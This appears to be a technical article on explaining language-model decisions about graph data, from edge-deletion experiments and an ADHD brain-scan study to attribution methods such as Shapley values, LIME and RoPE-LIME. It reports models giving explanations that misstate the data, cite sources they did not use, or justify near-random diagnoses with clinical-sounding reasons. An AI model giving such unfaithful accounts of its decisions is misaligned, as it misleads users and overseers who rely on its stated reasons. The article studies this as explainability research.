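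This makes an unchanged answer harder to interpret. Suppose the model fetches the labels of P2, P3 and P4 and answers "Computer Vision". The developer then deletes the three citations and runs the model again. It searches the titles instead, finds other papers on images and gives the same answer. The citations were unnecessary, but they may well have shaped the first answer.

Another experiment suggests that Graph-as-Code uses edges when it has them, although it can evidently do without them. Finkelshtein and colleagues shuffled the edges at random, which gave the model wrong neighbours instead of none. On Cora, Graph-as-Code fell from 85.2% to 56.5%, below the 64.2% that prompting achieved without neighbours. Two-hop prompting fell further, from 83.4% to 44.5%.

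Shuffling had a large effect even on Cornell, where accuracy with two-hop prompting fell from 84.2% to 60.1%. Mismatched labels are unlikely to be the main cause, since Cornell's real neighbours also seldom share the target's category. The text of unrelated pages may have distracted the model. An explanation for a Cornell page may therefore still have to mention a link if the link is wrong, even though deletion alone would have suggested that Cornell's edges hardly matter.

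### What the log of a program proves

Graph-as-Code leaves a record of which data the model fetched. The developer's software runs each command, so it can save every command and output even if the provider hides the model's reasoning. With prompting, the developer knows only that the model received the whole prompt.

In one published log, the model classified a Cora paper called "A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Job-Shop Scheduling". It first fetched the title and wrote that the title strongly suggested Reinforcement Learning. It then fetched the neighbours' labels to confirm this. Four of the five known labels were Reinforcement Learning and one was Neural Networks. The model answered Reinforcement Learning and added that the Neural Networks label also supported this answer, since the two fields are related.

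The log can rule out explanations that cite the neighbours' titles as retrieved evidence, because the model never fetched them. But it does not prove that the neighbours' labels affected the answer. The model had named the category before it looked them up, and it treated even the one conflicting label as support. A developer could test whether they did by returning false labels at the second step, such as "Theory" for all five neighbours, and continuing the run several times. If the answer stayed the same, the look-up probably made little difference.

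Research on other tasks shows that a model can receive information without using it properly. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that required a chemistry simulator and checked the logs to see which values each model had computed and seen. On numerical questions, when the simulator's report was in a separate file, GPT-5.2 answered correctly in only 82% of the runs in which it had seen the right value. It often skipped the report and read the same result, with more digits, from a file it had created itself. It then cut off the extra digits instead of rounding, and so chose a wrong option. The logs were still useful because they showed which file each model had opened.

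A related problem is that models can cite retrieved documents they did not genuinely rely on. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found this in up to 57% of citations. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what AI agents do, recommends recording both a tool's output and how it shaped later decisions. A log of fetched data cannot show this influence, so the developer has to change the output and see whether later decisions change.

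A log explains more when the program computes the answer itself. Finkelshtein and colleagues tested whether models could find the length of the shortest path between two nodes in random graphs of 50 nodes. Graph-as-Code made no errors at any path length, because the model wrote a standard search program and the software ran it. The code explains such an answer almost completely, provided the model copied the result correctly. In the job-shop example, by contrast, the program only fetched labels, and the model made the decision.

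Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, found evidence that this difference matters. They had 12 open models fill in a structure such as a checklist, which fully determined the correct answer, and then give that answer. On a fact-checking dataset, about 72% of answers matched the models' own checklists, but only 49% matched both before and after the researchers edited the checklist. The problem largely disappeared when an external tool calculated the answer from the checklist.

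### The neighbours or the shape of the graph

The large effect of edges on Cora seems to conflict with two studies that found little use for graph structure. In *Can LLMs Effectively Leverage Graph Structural Information through Prompts in Text-Attributed Graphs*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that developed TGTalker, studied GPT-3.5 and the open model Llama 2. They concluded that the models process a description of a graph as a paragraph of text, without using its connections.

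One experiment removed the phrases describing connections, such as "It has following neighbor papers at hop 1", but kept the neighbours' titles. On a set of computer-science papers from 2023, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 71.1% to 70.9%. With four other prompt styles, accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

They also rewired the neighbourhood, changing the stated links between papers in the prompt but keeping the titles the same. One version attached every second-hop paper to a single, randomly chosen direct neighbour, and another linked the direct neighbours in a path. Averaged over the rewired versions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by 0.6 points on Cora and fell by 1 point on ogbn-arxiv. The same rewiring lowered the accuracy of GCN, a GNN, by 10.5 points on ogbn-arxiv.

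In *When Structure Doesn't Help*, Xu, You and Ma (2025) reached a similar conclusion with open models. They trained a small adapter that converts nodes into input for the language model, which an ordinary API does not allow. They compared three input formats: a tree of neighbours with numbers that encode each position, a random, unordered selection of direct neighbours, and the target node alone. With these formats, in that order, the model scored 88.1%, 88.6% and 85.4% on Cora. On a collection of university pages that includes Cornell, it scored 66.4%, 82.0% and 91.1%, so it did best without any neighbours.

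Distinguishing two roles of an edge resolves most of the disagreement. An edge determines which nodes' text and labels reach the model, and it also forms part of the graph's shape, the pattern of links between nodes. Experiments that changed which text and labels reached the model had large effects on Cora, while those that mainly changed the shape had small ones.

| Experiment | What changed | Accuracy before and after |
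|---|---|---|
| Finkelshtein and colleagues, Cora | Added text and labels of neighbours up to two hops away | 64.2% → 83.4% |
| Finkelshtein and colleagues, Cora | Replaced the real neighbours with random ones | 83.4% → 44.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, Cora | Kept the same papers but changed the links between them | 68.3% → 68.6–69.4% |
| Xu and colleagues, Cora | Replaced an ordered tree with an unordered selection | 88.1% → 88.6% |

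The clearest comparison is between the two kinds of random rewiring. Both produce a false graph, but only shuffling across the whole dataset changes which papers the model reads about. Comparing an ordered tree with an unordered selection is less clear, because the two formats can also contain different neighbours.

Huang and colleagues also separated the neighbours' text from their labels. Given only the target's title, GPT-3.5 was 61.8% accurate on Cora. The direct neighbours' titles raised accuracy to 69.6%, and their labels raised it to 73.9%. On a dataset of products, the titles added 2.0 points and the labels another 4.8. In a further experiment, accuracy fell when the researchers removed neighbours in the target's category from the prompt and rose when they removed the others.

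Neighbours help less when the model sees more of the target's own text. On Cora, the neighbours' titles and labels added 12.1 points when the target had only a title, but 6.4 when its abstract was included. On ogbn-arxiv, the gain fell from 4.5 points to 1.1. Finkelshtein and colleagues used only titles, which may partly explain the reliance on edges they found on Cora.

Some disagreement remains. Xu and colleagues found that even the neighbours' text added little on Cora and hurt performance on the university pages, although prompting o4-mini with two hops helped slightly on those pages. Their models had trained on 80% of the nodes, so the models had already learned what each category looks like. Their prompts also contained no neighbour labels. Either difference could explain the smaller gain on Cora, and the experiments don't show which matters more.

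These results also leave open whether language models can use a graph's shape. A paper's category is often clear from its own words and those of the papers around it, so a model has little need to use anything else on such datasets. On the shortest-path task, where the shape determines the answer, prompting was perfect for nodes up to two hops apart and failed beyond that, because the prompt did not contain the rest of the graph. *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (2025) tested models with special components for encoding graphs, on questions that may require the full structure. Two did almost no better than text-only versions, and a third did worse. These findings don't show what current API-only models do with the shape when a prompt describes it.

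Telling a user that "the model ignored the citation graph" would be misleading even if GPT-3.5 treated the neighbours as an unordered list, because the software used the citations to choose those neighbours. In the library example, a fuller explanation would be that the software selected P2, P3 and P4 because P1 cites them, and that two of them are labelled Computer Vision. The explanation could probably omit the links among those three papers, given the evidence from Cora.

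### Predicting ADHD from brain connectivity

Citation datasets have informative text and, often, informative neighbours. Roy and Saifuddin (2026), in *Surface Cues Over Structure*, studied a graph task in which nearly all the relevant information should lie in the connections. They asked six language models to distinguish people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from people without it, using brain scans taken at rest. The data cover 280 people with ADHD and 488 controls.

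Each subject's graph has 116 nodes, one for each brain region. An edge's weight is the correlation between two regions' activity over time. The researchers kept the strongest 10% of the possible connections, which left 667 edges, and wrote them out as a list. Of the six models, four were small open models that ran locally. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, ran through APIs, and only Luna has closed weights.

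The study had five probes. The first varied whether the prompt named the regions or only numbered them. The second replaced each raw correlation *W* with a z-score, (*W* − *μ*)/*σ*, which shows how many standard deviations *σ* that connection lies from its average *μ* across subjects. Neither change alters which regions are connected.

Always answering "control" would be right 63.5% of the time, so accuracy alone can be misleading. Recall is the share of a group that the model identifies correctly, and balanced accuracy is the average of the two groups' recalls. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of about 50%. The figures below are for Luna and Llama-3.1-8B, one of the small open models, with balanced accuracy calculated from the published recalls.

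| Input | Luna: ADHD recall | Luna: control recall | Luna: balanced | Llama: ADHD recall | Llama: control recall | Llama: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw values, numbered regions | 36.1% | 66.5% | 51.3% | 19.1% | 82.7% | 50.9% |
| Raw values, names in each edge | 33.6% | 65.8% | 49.7% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 51.1% |
| z-scores, numbered regions | 42.3% | 54.5% | 48.4% | 92.8% | 4.7% | 48.8% |
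| z-scores, names in each edge | 96.8% | 3.3% | 50.0% | 67.9% | 28.7% | 48.3% |

The format changed which diagnosis the models favoured, but not how well they told the groups apart. With z-scores and region names, Luna diagnosed ADHD in almost every subject. Qwen2.5, another open model, classified every subject as a control when it had raw values and names in each edge. An explanation that named only brain connections would omit the number format, which had a large effect on these predictions.

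The third probe tested whether the models could find structure in the graph. For each subject, they had to list the 20 most connected regions, known as hubs, and the 10 pairs of brain networks with the most edges between or within them. An answer counted as correct if at least 60% of it matched the true list. Luna listed the hubs correctly for 593 subjects and the network pairs for 751. DeepSeek-V4 did so for 307 and 666 subjects, while Llama got no hub list right. Luna could extract much of the structure from the text, although its diagnoses were no better than guessing.

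In the fourth probe, the models received a list of a subject's 20 hubs and made a diagnosis. Roy and Saifuddin then replaced 5 or 10 of the hubs with less connected regions. In the "clinical" version, the replacements were limited to three brain networks that earlier research links to ADHD, and in the other version they were random. If a model relied on the clinically relevant part of the graph, the clinical changes should have affected it more than the random ones.

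Sensitivity varied widely between models. Qwen3 changed up to 74% of its predictions, and Qwen2.5 at most 14%. Replacing 10 hubs did not consistently have a greater effect than replacing 5. The study compared clinical with random changes in 36 settings, which combined six models, three prompt formats and two numbers of hubs. Only five settings showed a significant difference, and about two would be expected by chance alone.

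Those 36 comparisons rest on McNemar's test, which has a limitation here. Let *b* be the number of subjects whose prediction is right in the first condition and wrong in the second, and *c* the number for whom the reverse is true. The test calculates

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

and a small *p* means that *b* and *c* differ by more than chance would explain. Like average accuracy, the test misses changes that cancel out, which are likely when a model is guessing. The 31 non-significant results therefore do not prove that clinical and random changes had the same effect.

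The two API models ran at their providers' default settings, so random sampling may also have changed some predictions. Running the unchanged prompt twice would have shown how many, but all three of the study's comparisons involve an altered hub list.

### Justifications that contradict the data

In the final probe, Luna, Llama and DeepSeek-V4 each received the connection counts within and between brain networks for 10 subjects, five from each group, and gave a diagnosis with a short reason for each subject. Roy and Saifuddin checked the reasons by hand against the counts. Luna diagnosed ADHD in all 10 subjects and Llama in none, so each was right for five. DeepSeek-V4 was right for three.

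DeepSeek-V4 gave opposite diagnoses for two subjects who each had a single connection within the dorsal attention network. For one, it called the network "nearly disconnected" but described the overall profile as balanced and typical of a healthy control. For the other, it called the same count "extremely low" and typical of ADHD. Both diagnoses were wrong. Other counts may have differed between the two subjects, but a user who read only one of the explanations would not learn that the model could interpret the same value in the opposite way.

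In another case, Llama correctly identified a control but gave low connectivity between networks as the reason. This misdescribed the data, because one of the relevant counts was 90, which is high compared with other subjects. The mistake is less surprising if Llama had only that subject's counts and no typical values for comparison.

Some of the other examples are weaker evidence. Luna and Llama gave opposite diagnoses for the same subject and cited different networks, but this shows only that two models can disagree. Luna also gave nearly the same reason for two subjects with different true diagnoses, but the subjects had similar counts (1, 12 and 19 for one, and 1, 15 and 22 for the other), so a consistent model would give similar reasons.

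An explanation can be faithful even if it misstates the data. If Llama treated 90 as a low number and chose "control" for that reason, its explanation gave the real cause and revealed a mistake. Testing this would require changing the count and checking whether Llama's answer changes.

### What a near-chance task can show

The poor results may be due as much to the scans as to the language models. *ADHD-200 Global Competition* (Brown, Sidhu and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier contest on data from the same collection, in which 21 teams tried to distinguish controls from two types of ADHD. Brown and colleagues' own entry had the highest accuracy, 62.5%, and used no scan data, relying instead on age, gender, handedness, IQ scores and the site that collected the data. None of the scan-based methods they tried did as well, although those methods could learn from hundreds of labelled subjects.

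Newer methods may extract more from the scans. A GNN trained on the same 667-edge lists would help show how much diagnostic information they contain, but Roy and Saifuddin compare their results with a baseline that always guesses "control". If the lists contain very little, even a model that read them perfectly would score near 50%, and its predictions might well depend on the prompt's wording or number format.

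The study is therefore weak evidence that language models ignore connections in general. On Cora, false edges lowered o4-mini's score by almost 39 points, so it was clearly using information from the edges. A more informative test would keep the brain-graph format but add an artificial difference between the groups that a simple classifier could detect. If Luna still answered at random, the failure would be due to the model.

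Two of the findings probably carry over to other tasks. Luna identified hubs well but could not diagnose anyone, so a model's ability to describe a graph is poor evidence that it bases its decision on that description. The models also wrote specific, clinical-sounding reasons for diagnoses that were no better than guesses. A lender or hospital could face the same problem with any outcome that its data barely predict. Before showing users a model's reasons, the lender or hospital should check the recall for each class on cases with known outcomes. On overall accuracy, Qwen2.5 would have looked like the best model in the study because it tended to answer "control".

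## Estimating influence on a single decision from queries alone

Deleting edges across a whole dataset shows what a model usually relies on, but explaining a single decision requires a score for each part of one prompt. When an API returns only a category name, the developer has to compute a numerical score from repeated calls.

Let *N* be the set of parts to score, such as the target paper's text and each paper it cites. For any subset *S* of *N*, let *v*(*S*) be the share of repeated calls that give the original answer (the one the user received) when the prompt contains only the instructions, the category list, and the parts in *S*.

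Suppose a new paper arrives at the library. The prompt contains the paper's text, T, and two papers it cites, A and B, both labeled Computer Vision. The model classifies the new paper as Computer Vision, and the developer then measures *v* for every combination of these parts. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Parts shown | None | T | A | B | T, A | T, B | A, B | T, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
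| *v* | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

The model answers "Computer Vision" in 85% of calls with the full prompt and in 10% with the instructions alone. Adding one labelled neighbour to the instructions raises the share to 60%. A second neighbour adds only 5 points, because it mostly repeats the information from the first.

### Removing one part at a time

The simplest attribution method is leave-one-out, which removes each part in turn from the full prompt and records the drop:

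$$\phi_i^{\text{LOO}} = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Removing the paper's own text, T, lowers the share from 0.85 to 0.65, a drop of 0.20. Removing either neighbour, A or B, lowers it only to 0.80, a drop of 0.05. By this measure, the text mattered four times as much as either neighbour. But removing A and B together lowers the share to 0.30, a drop of 0.55. Leave-one-out doesn't detect this because when only one neighbour is removed, the other still supports the same answer.

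The flaw matters wherever credit has consequences, such as payment. In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) want to pay websites for their contributions to AI search answers, and warn that leave-one-out undercredits sources with the same evidence. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes two copyright owners with nearly identical data, who could both receive almost no royalties even if the model depends heavily on that data.

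Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this problem on a current API-only model, using long documents instead of graphs. They took 32 questions that GPT-6.1 Sol answered correctly from documents that state the required fact more than once. After they covered the passage that annotators had marked as the source, 93.8% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 53.1% after they covered every copy they knew of. For about four answers in ten, covering only the marked passage made it look unnecessary, although the answer depended on the fact in it. Every input contained a copy by design, so the figures show how badly single deletions fail when duplicates exist, not how often duplicates occur. Duplicates are probably the normal case in a citation graph like Cora, where most neighbours share the target's category.

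One remedy is to delete duplicates as a group. In the library example, the developer needs only two versions of the prompt to measure *v*(T, A, B) − *v*(T) = 0.55. Labels make the groups easy to find here, but Yuan and colleagues had to search for copies automatically, and masking the copies they found lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's survival rate only to 68.8%. If either neighbour is enough for the answer, the developer still cannot tell from any pattern of deletions whether the model relied on A, B or both.

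### Sharing credit among the parts

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, takes every combination into account. Imagine adding the parts to an empty prompt in a random order and recording how much *v* rises as each one arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. With *n* parts, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

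The fraction is the probability that exactly the parts in *S* arrive before part *i*. For neighbour A, the calculation is:

| Parts already in the prompt | Rise when A joins | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1/3 | 0.167 |
| T | 0.50 | 1/6 | 0.083 |
| B | 0.05 | 1/6 | 0.008 |
| T and B | 0.05 | 1/3 | 0.017 |

A and B therefore each have a Shapley value of 0.275. T adds 0.20 whatever else the prompt contains, so its value is 0.20. The three Shapley values add up to 0.75, the difference between the full prompt and the empty one. The leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.30, so they account for less than half of it.

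Users may misread A's Shapley value of 0.275 as the effect of removing A. Removing A from the real prompt lowers the share by only 0.05. The Shapley value is an average that also includes prompts nobody sent, such as one with A and no text. The EU Court of Justice suggested telling people whether different data would have changed the result. Deleting A, or A and B together, from the real prompt tests this directly.

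### LIME and the choice of weights

LIME, which Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced with a co-author, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one prediction. The developer removes random combinations of parts, records the answers, and looks for the weighted sum that best reproduces them. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is 1 when part *i* is in the prompt and 0 when it is not, LIME chooses the numbers *β* that minimise

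$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\Bigl(v(z) - \beta_0 - \sum_i \beta_i z_i\Bigr)^2$$

Each *β<sub>i</sub>* is the attribution for part *i*. The weight *π*(*z*) is larger for prompts that resemble the original, so the formula fits best near the decision being explained.

The choice of weights can decide which part comes out on top. Applied to all eight prompts in the example, the method gives:

| Weight of each prompt | T | A | B |
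|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all prompts | 0.20 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Halved for each missing part | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Quartered for each missing part | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The faster the weights fall, the closer the scores get to those of leave-one-out. By changing the weights, a developer could therefore report that the neighbours mattered more than, as much as or less than the text, without making any new calls. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports more generally that LIME's usual weights and those that produce Shapley values distribute credit differently when parts interact.

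Lundberg and Lee used this connection to estimate Shapley values by regression. Their method, KernelSHAP, appears in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). For a prompt that contains *k* of the *n* parts, the weight, as *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) writes it out, is proportional to

$$\pi(z) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and full prompts, so the formula must match both exactly. When there are more than a few parts, the developer runs only a sample of the combinations. This makes the explanation partly random, a problem that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines for LIME.

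Regression does not entirely solve the problem of duplicates either. Yuan and colleagues applied a related method, ContextCite, to an open model. When a fact appeared only once, the passage that stated it had an average rank of 2.7. When the fact had copies, the annotated passage ranked 13th and received about a third of the usual score, because the method split the credit among the copies. The same problem could easily arise for a paper with ten neighbours in the same category. A list of the top five influences might include none of these neighbours, even if together they determined the answer, so the developer should also report a total for the group.

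### How many calls it takes

Three parts have 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 subsets, including the empty one. At 20 calls per subset, explaining one decision in the example takes 160 calls. A prompt with 20 parts has 1,048,576 subsets, which would take about 21 million calls. Leave-one-out needs only 21 versions of that prompt, or 420 calls.

Twenty calls per version is not many, however. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured share and the true one, after *m* calls is

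$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{v(1-v)}{m}}$$

For *v* = 0.85 and *m* = 20, the standard error is 0.08, which is larger than the leave-one-out effect of 0.05 for neighbour A. Because that effect is the difference between two measured shares, each with its own error, its standard error is larger still, at about 0.12. A developer could well see the original answer become more common after removing A. Reducing the standard error of the difference to half the effect would take about 460 calls for each version of the prompt.

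The Shapley values are easier to distinguish from zero, because each one combines all 160 calls and because the neighbours' values are larger. Their standard errors are about 0.07, so a score of 0.275 is clearly above zero. The scores of A and T differ by 0.075 with a standard error of 0.10, so after 160 calls the developer can say that both mattered but not which mattered more. Deleting A and B together gives the clearest result for the least money, a drop of 0.55 with a standard error of 0.13, from 40 calls.

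With 20 parts, varying many parts at once is more efficient than repeating a few prompts. Suppose the developer makes 400 calls, includes each part with probability one half every time, and fits an unweighted regression to the answers. Every call then provides information about all 20 parts, and the standard error of each score is about 0.05 at most. Leave-one-out uses slightly more calls and has more than twice the error. However, the typical prompt in the regression is missing about half the parts, so the scores describe the model's behaviour on prompts quite different from the one that produced the decision.

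Patel and colleagues' method, MaxShapley, saves calls by not rerunning the model. A second language model breaks the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. MaxShapley then computes exact Shapley values from the ratings, crediting each point to its best supporting sources. On MuSiQUE, a set of questions that require combining facts, the overlap between the highest-scoring sources and those that human annotators considered relevant was 0.88 out of 1. MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens that exact Shapley values required, and KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality.

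These ratings measure support, not influence. If GPT-6 Astra filed a paper under Computer Vision because of a misleading neighbour, a second model might rate the paper's abstract as the best support for that category and give the neighbour a low rating. Only rerunning GPT-6 Astra without the neighbour would reveal the neighbour's effect. MaxShapley suits its purpose of paying for useful content, but it is a weaker basis for explaining a model's decision to a person.

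### Random outputs and the Shapley guarantees

The usual argument for Shapley values is that they satisfy fairness rules. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the total effect, symmetry requires equal scores for parts that contribute equally, and the null-player rule gives zero to a part that never changes anything. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examined which of these rules still hold when the model's output is random.

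Efficiency fails if the developer makes new calls for every comparison. When all the scores are added up, each intermediate result, such as *v*(T, A), appears with both plus and minus signs, and these terms should cancel. If one batch of calls gives 0.80 and the next gives 0.70, they don't cancel. Naudot and colleagues restore efficiency by caching one result for each subset and reusing it throughout. Caching also reduces the number of subset measurements from *n*·2<sup>*n*</sup> to 2<sup>*n*</sup>, or from 24 to 8 in the library example.

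Symmetry and the null-player rule hold with or without caching, but they guarantee much less than they seem to because they apply only to the measured values. Two parts get identical scores if their measurements match in every combination, and a part gets zero if adding it never changes the measurement. When outputs are random, even two exact copies of a paper will seldom have matching measurements, and an irrelevant part will usually score somewhat above or below zero.

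Efficiency also doesn't show that the scores are accurate. If a developer makes one call per subset and caches the results, every *v* is 0 or 1, and the scores add up exactly but might still be badly wrong. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a model look less random than it is. Averaging 20 calls per subset and caching the average reduces the noise and keeps the total consistent. Publishing the standard errors shows users how much noise is left.

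*llmSHAP* also includes a method that needs fewer queries. It computes Shapley values within a sliding window of neighbouring parts and keeps everything outside the window in the prompt. This breaks the symmetry rule. If the library's prompt lists T, A and B in that order and the window covers two parts, T scores 0.20, A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.275. A and B have exactly the same effect on the model, but A scores lower because it shares one of its windows with T, and B is always in the prompt for that window, which reduces the effect of removing A. A paper's neighbours, unlike the words in a sentence, have no natural order, so their scores would depend on how the software happened to list them.

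Naudot and colleagues tested the methods on gpt-4.1-mini by asking it to name a disease from a list of symptoms. Cached Shapley values stayed closest to the uncached ones as the number of symptoms changed. Leave-one-out fluctuated most, and a window of three symptoms fell in between. The time needed to compute full Shapley values grew exponentially between 4 and 10 symptoms. The uncached values used as the standard were themselves random, so the experiment measures how well the methods agree, not which of them is right.

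### When the answer is more than a label

A free-text answer rarely comes back word for word, so the share of identical answers is close to zero for any prompt. Naudot and colleagues instead converted each answer to a list of numbers *E*(*R*) with a small text encoder and measured how similar it was to the original answer:

$$\kappa(R_N, R_S) = \frac{E(R_N) \cdot E(R_S)}{\lVert E(R_N) \rVert\,\lVert E(R_S) \rVert}$$

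Here *R<sub>N</sub>* is the answer to the full prompt and *R<sub>S</sub>* is the answer to a prompt with only the parts in *S*. This number replaces *v*(*S*). It works best when answers that differ in wording also differ in substance. An encoder could produce nearly identical embeddings for two long answers that differ only in saying "type 1" or "type 2" diabetes, even though that difference determines the classification. If the text contains a decision, it is safer to extract it and return to counting.

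Using a language model to grade the answers introduces errors. Patel and colleagues found that two answers that meant the same thing to human readers received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0, even though repeated grades for the same answer hardly varied. An attribution based on such grades could credit a source for changing only the phrasing of an answer.

Similarity also needs a baseline, since two answers to the same prompt differ by chance. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a method, DBSA, that includes one. DBSA replaces one word of the prompt with a word of similar meaning and collects many answers to both versions. It then compares the answers to the original prompt with one another and with the answers to the altered prompt. A word counts as influential only if the edit changes the answers by more than their ordinary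 variation, and DBSA reports a *p*-value for each word. In a clinical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect, though a heat map without the test would still have highlighted them.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method called ESCI. The developer collects about 20,000 responses from the target model and trains a small network to tell real pairs of prompts and responses from mismatched ones. The developer then uses this network to train another, the interpreter, which picks out the prompt sentences that best account for a chosen sentence of the response. After that, an explanation takes no further API calls. The paper's version of LIME used 1,000 calls per prompt, so ESCI takes fewer API calls in total after about 20 prompts.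 If the provider replaces the model, the developer has to collect new responses and train again.

To test faithfulness, Rezaee and colleagues gave the target model only the selected sentences, then only the others, and checked each time whether the new text still supported the chosen output sentence. A larger gap between the two results indicates greater faithfulness. They had models write short biographies from lists of facts and scored the new text by similarity and by logical entailment, which another network judged.

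| Method | Llama 3.1, entailment | Gemma 2, entailment | Llama 3.1, similarity | Gemma 2, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.301 | 0.298 |
| Model's own importance scores | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.099 | −0.065 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.107 | −0.152 |

ESCI clearly beats random choice and comes close to LIME on entailment, but LIME is far ahead on similarity. Rezaee and colleagues write that ESCI outperforms the target models' self-explanations, but their figures for Gemma 2 show the opposite on entailment, the measure they prefer. Both models in this test are open, though the researchers treated them as closed. They also applied ESCI to GPT-4o mini, which is API-only, but there they checked only whether its choices agreed with those of other language models. This is closer to a test of plausibility.

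### Scoring a closed model's answer with an open one

Another way to avoid repeated API calls is to use an open model in place of the closed one. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries the closed model once and keeps its answer fixed. It then gives an open model, whose probabilities are visible, the same prompt with different parts masked and computes the probability the open model assigns to that answer each time. A LIME-style regression turns the changes in probability into a score for each part, with more weight on masked prompts that the open model represents as similar to the original. The method uses the absolute value of each coefficient, so a part that made the answer less likely can score as highly as one that made it more likely.

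Picov and Goru developed RoPE-LIME, which they used to explain answers from gpt-4o-mini with an open Qwen model of about 8 billion parameters. In each of 50 general-knowledge questions, they marked by hand the five words they considered most influential, then measured how well the methods recovered them using the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly chosen words. RoPE-LIME scored 0.51, and gSMILE, an earlier method that queries the closed model again for every altered prompt, scored 0.37.

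They also compared ways of choosing which sentences to mask, using questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that marks the sentences needed for each answer. Masking several sentences at once scored higher than leave-one-out, with F1 of 0.93 against 0.85 for two or three sentences and 0.46 against 0.27 for nine to eleven. The scores for masking several sentences are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of several settings for each group of questions.

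It is unclear whether these scores explain the closed model's behaviour or the open model's. Once the closed model has answered, the calculation uses only the prompt, the answer and the open model. If two closed models answered "Computer Vision" to the same prompt, one because of the abstract and the other because of the neighbours' labels, RoPE-LIME would give both decisions the same explanation. The accuracy tests cannot detect this because they compare the scores with people's views of which words or sentences matter, not with any measured effect on gpt-4o-mini.

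Rauba and colleagues found little sign that different models rely on the same parts of a prompt, which would have made it reasonable to use one model as a stand-in for another. They ranked the words of a prompt by influence and compared the rankings across seven models. The correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, was 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and −0.07 between GPT-4 and the open Llama 3 8B. The highest for any pair was 0.44. Noise may explain some of the disagreement, particularly if few of the words had a real effect. Models might also agree more on the influence of whole papers and their labels than on that of single words, but none of these experiments tested that.

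An open model can still help the developer choose which API calls to make. The developer could use it to score all the subsets of a small prompt, or thousands of subsets of a large one. If the scores suggest that A and B act as a group, the developer would then delete both from the closed model's prompt and report the result of that test as the explanation.

### Parts of a graph that depend on each other

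All these methods treat the parts of a prompt as separate items that the developer can remove in any combination. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic even for documents retrieved to answer one question, because their contents tend to overlap. In a graph, the parts also depend on each other structurally. Removing P2 from the library removes its title, its label and its links to P1 and P5. In a prompt that covers two hops, P5 may disappear as well, since its only connection to P1 runs through P2. A score for P2 combines all these effects. Scores for entities in a knowledge graph also combine effects, because masking an entity masks its relations too, as in the random baselines of *Explaining Fine Tuned LLMs via Counterfactuals A Knowledge Graph Driven Framework* (2025).

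The developer can separate the effects with smaller edits. One version of the prompt keeps P2's title but hides its label, another keeps the label but hides the title, and a third lists P2 as a paper in the library without saying that P1 cites it. Treating the title, label and citation separately triples the number of parts for each neighbour, and some combinations make no sense, such as the line "P5 cites P2" in a prompt that never describes P2. It is usually better to start from what the user needs to know. To find out whether the neighbours' labels mattered, for example, the developer can hide them all at once.

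Deletion can also produce a graph unlike any real one. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that removing an atom or a bond from a molecule can leave a structure that breaks the rules of chemistry, which the network never saw in training. If the prediction then changes, the cause may be the unfamiliar structure rather than the missing atom or bond. *GInX-Eval* (2023) deals with this by training the GNN further on pruned graphs before measuring its accuracy. On one set of molecules, accuracy was still 85% after half the edges were removed at random, which suggests that many edges were redundant. Retraining cannot help explain an API-only model's decision, because it would produce a different model from the one that made the decision.

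*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) removes only a random share of the edges under test and finds that the resulting graphs stay closer to the originals than when all of those edges are removed. A developer could do the same with queries alone by deleting a different third of a paper's neighbours in each call. The effects would be smaller, so measuring them would take more calls.

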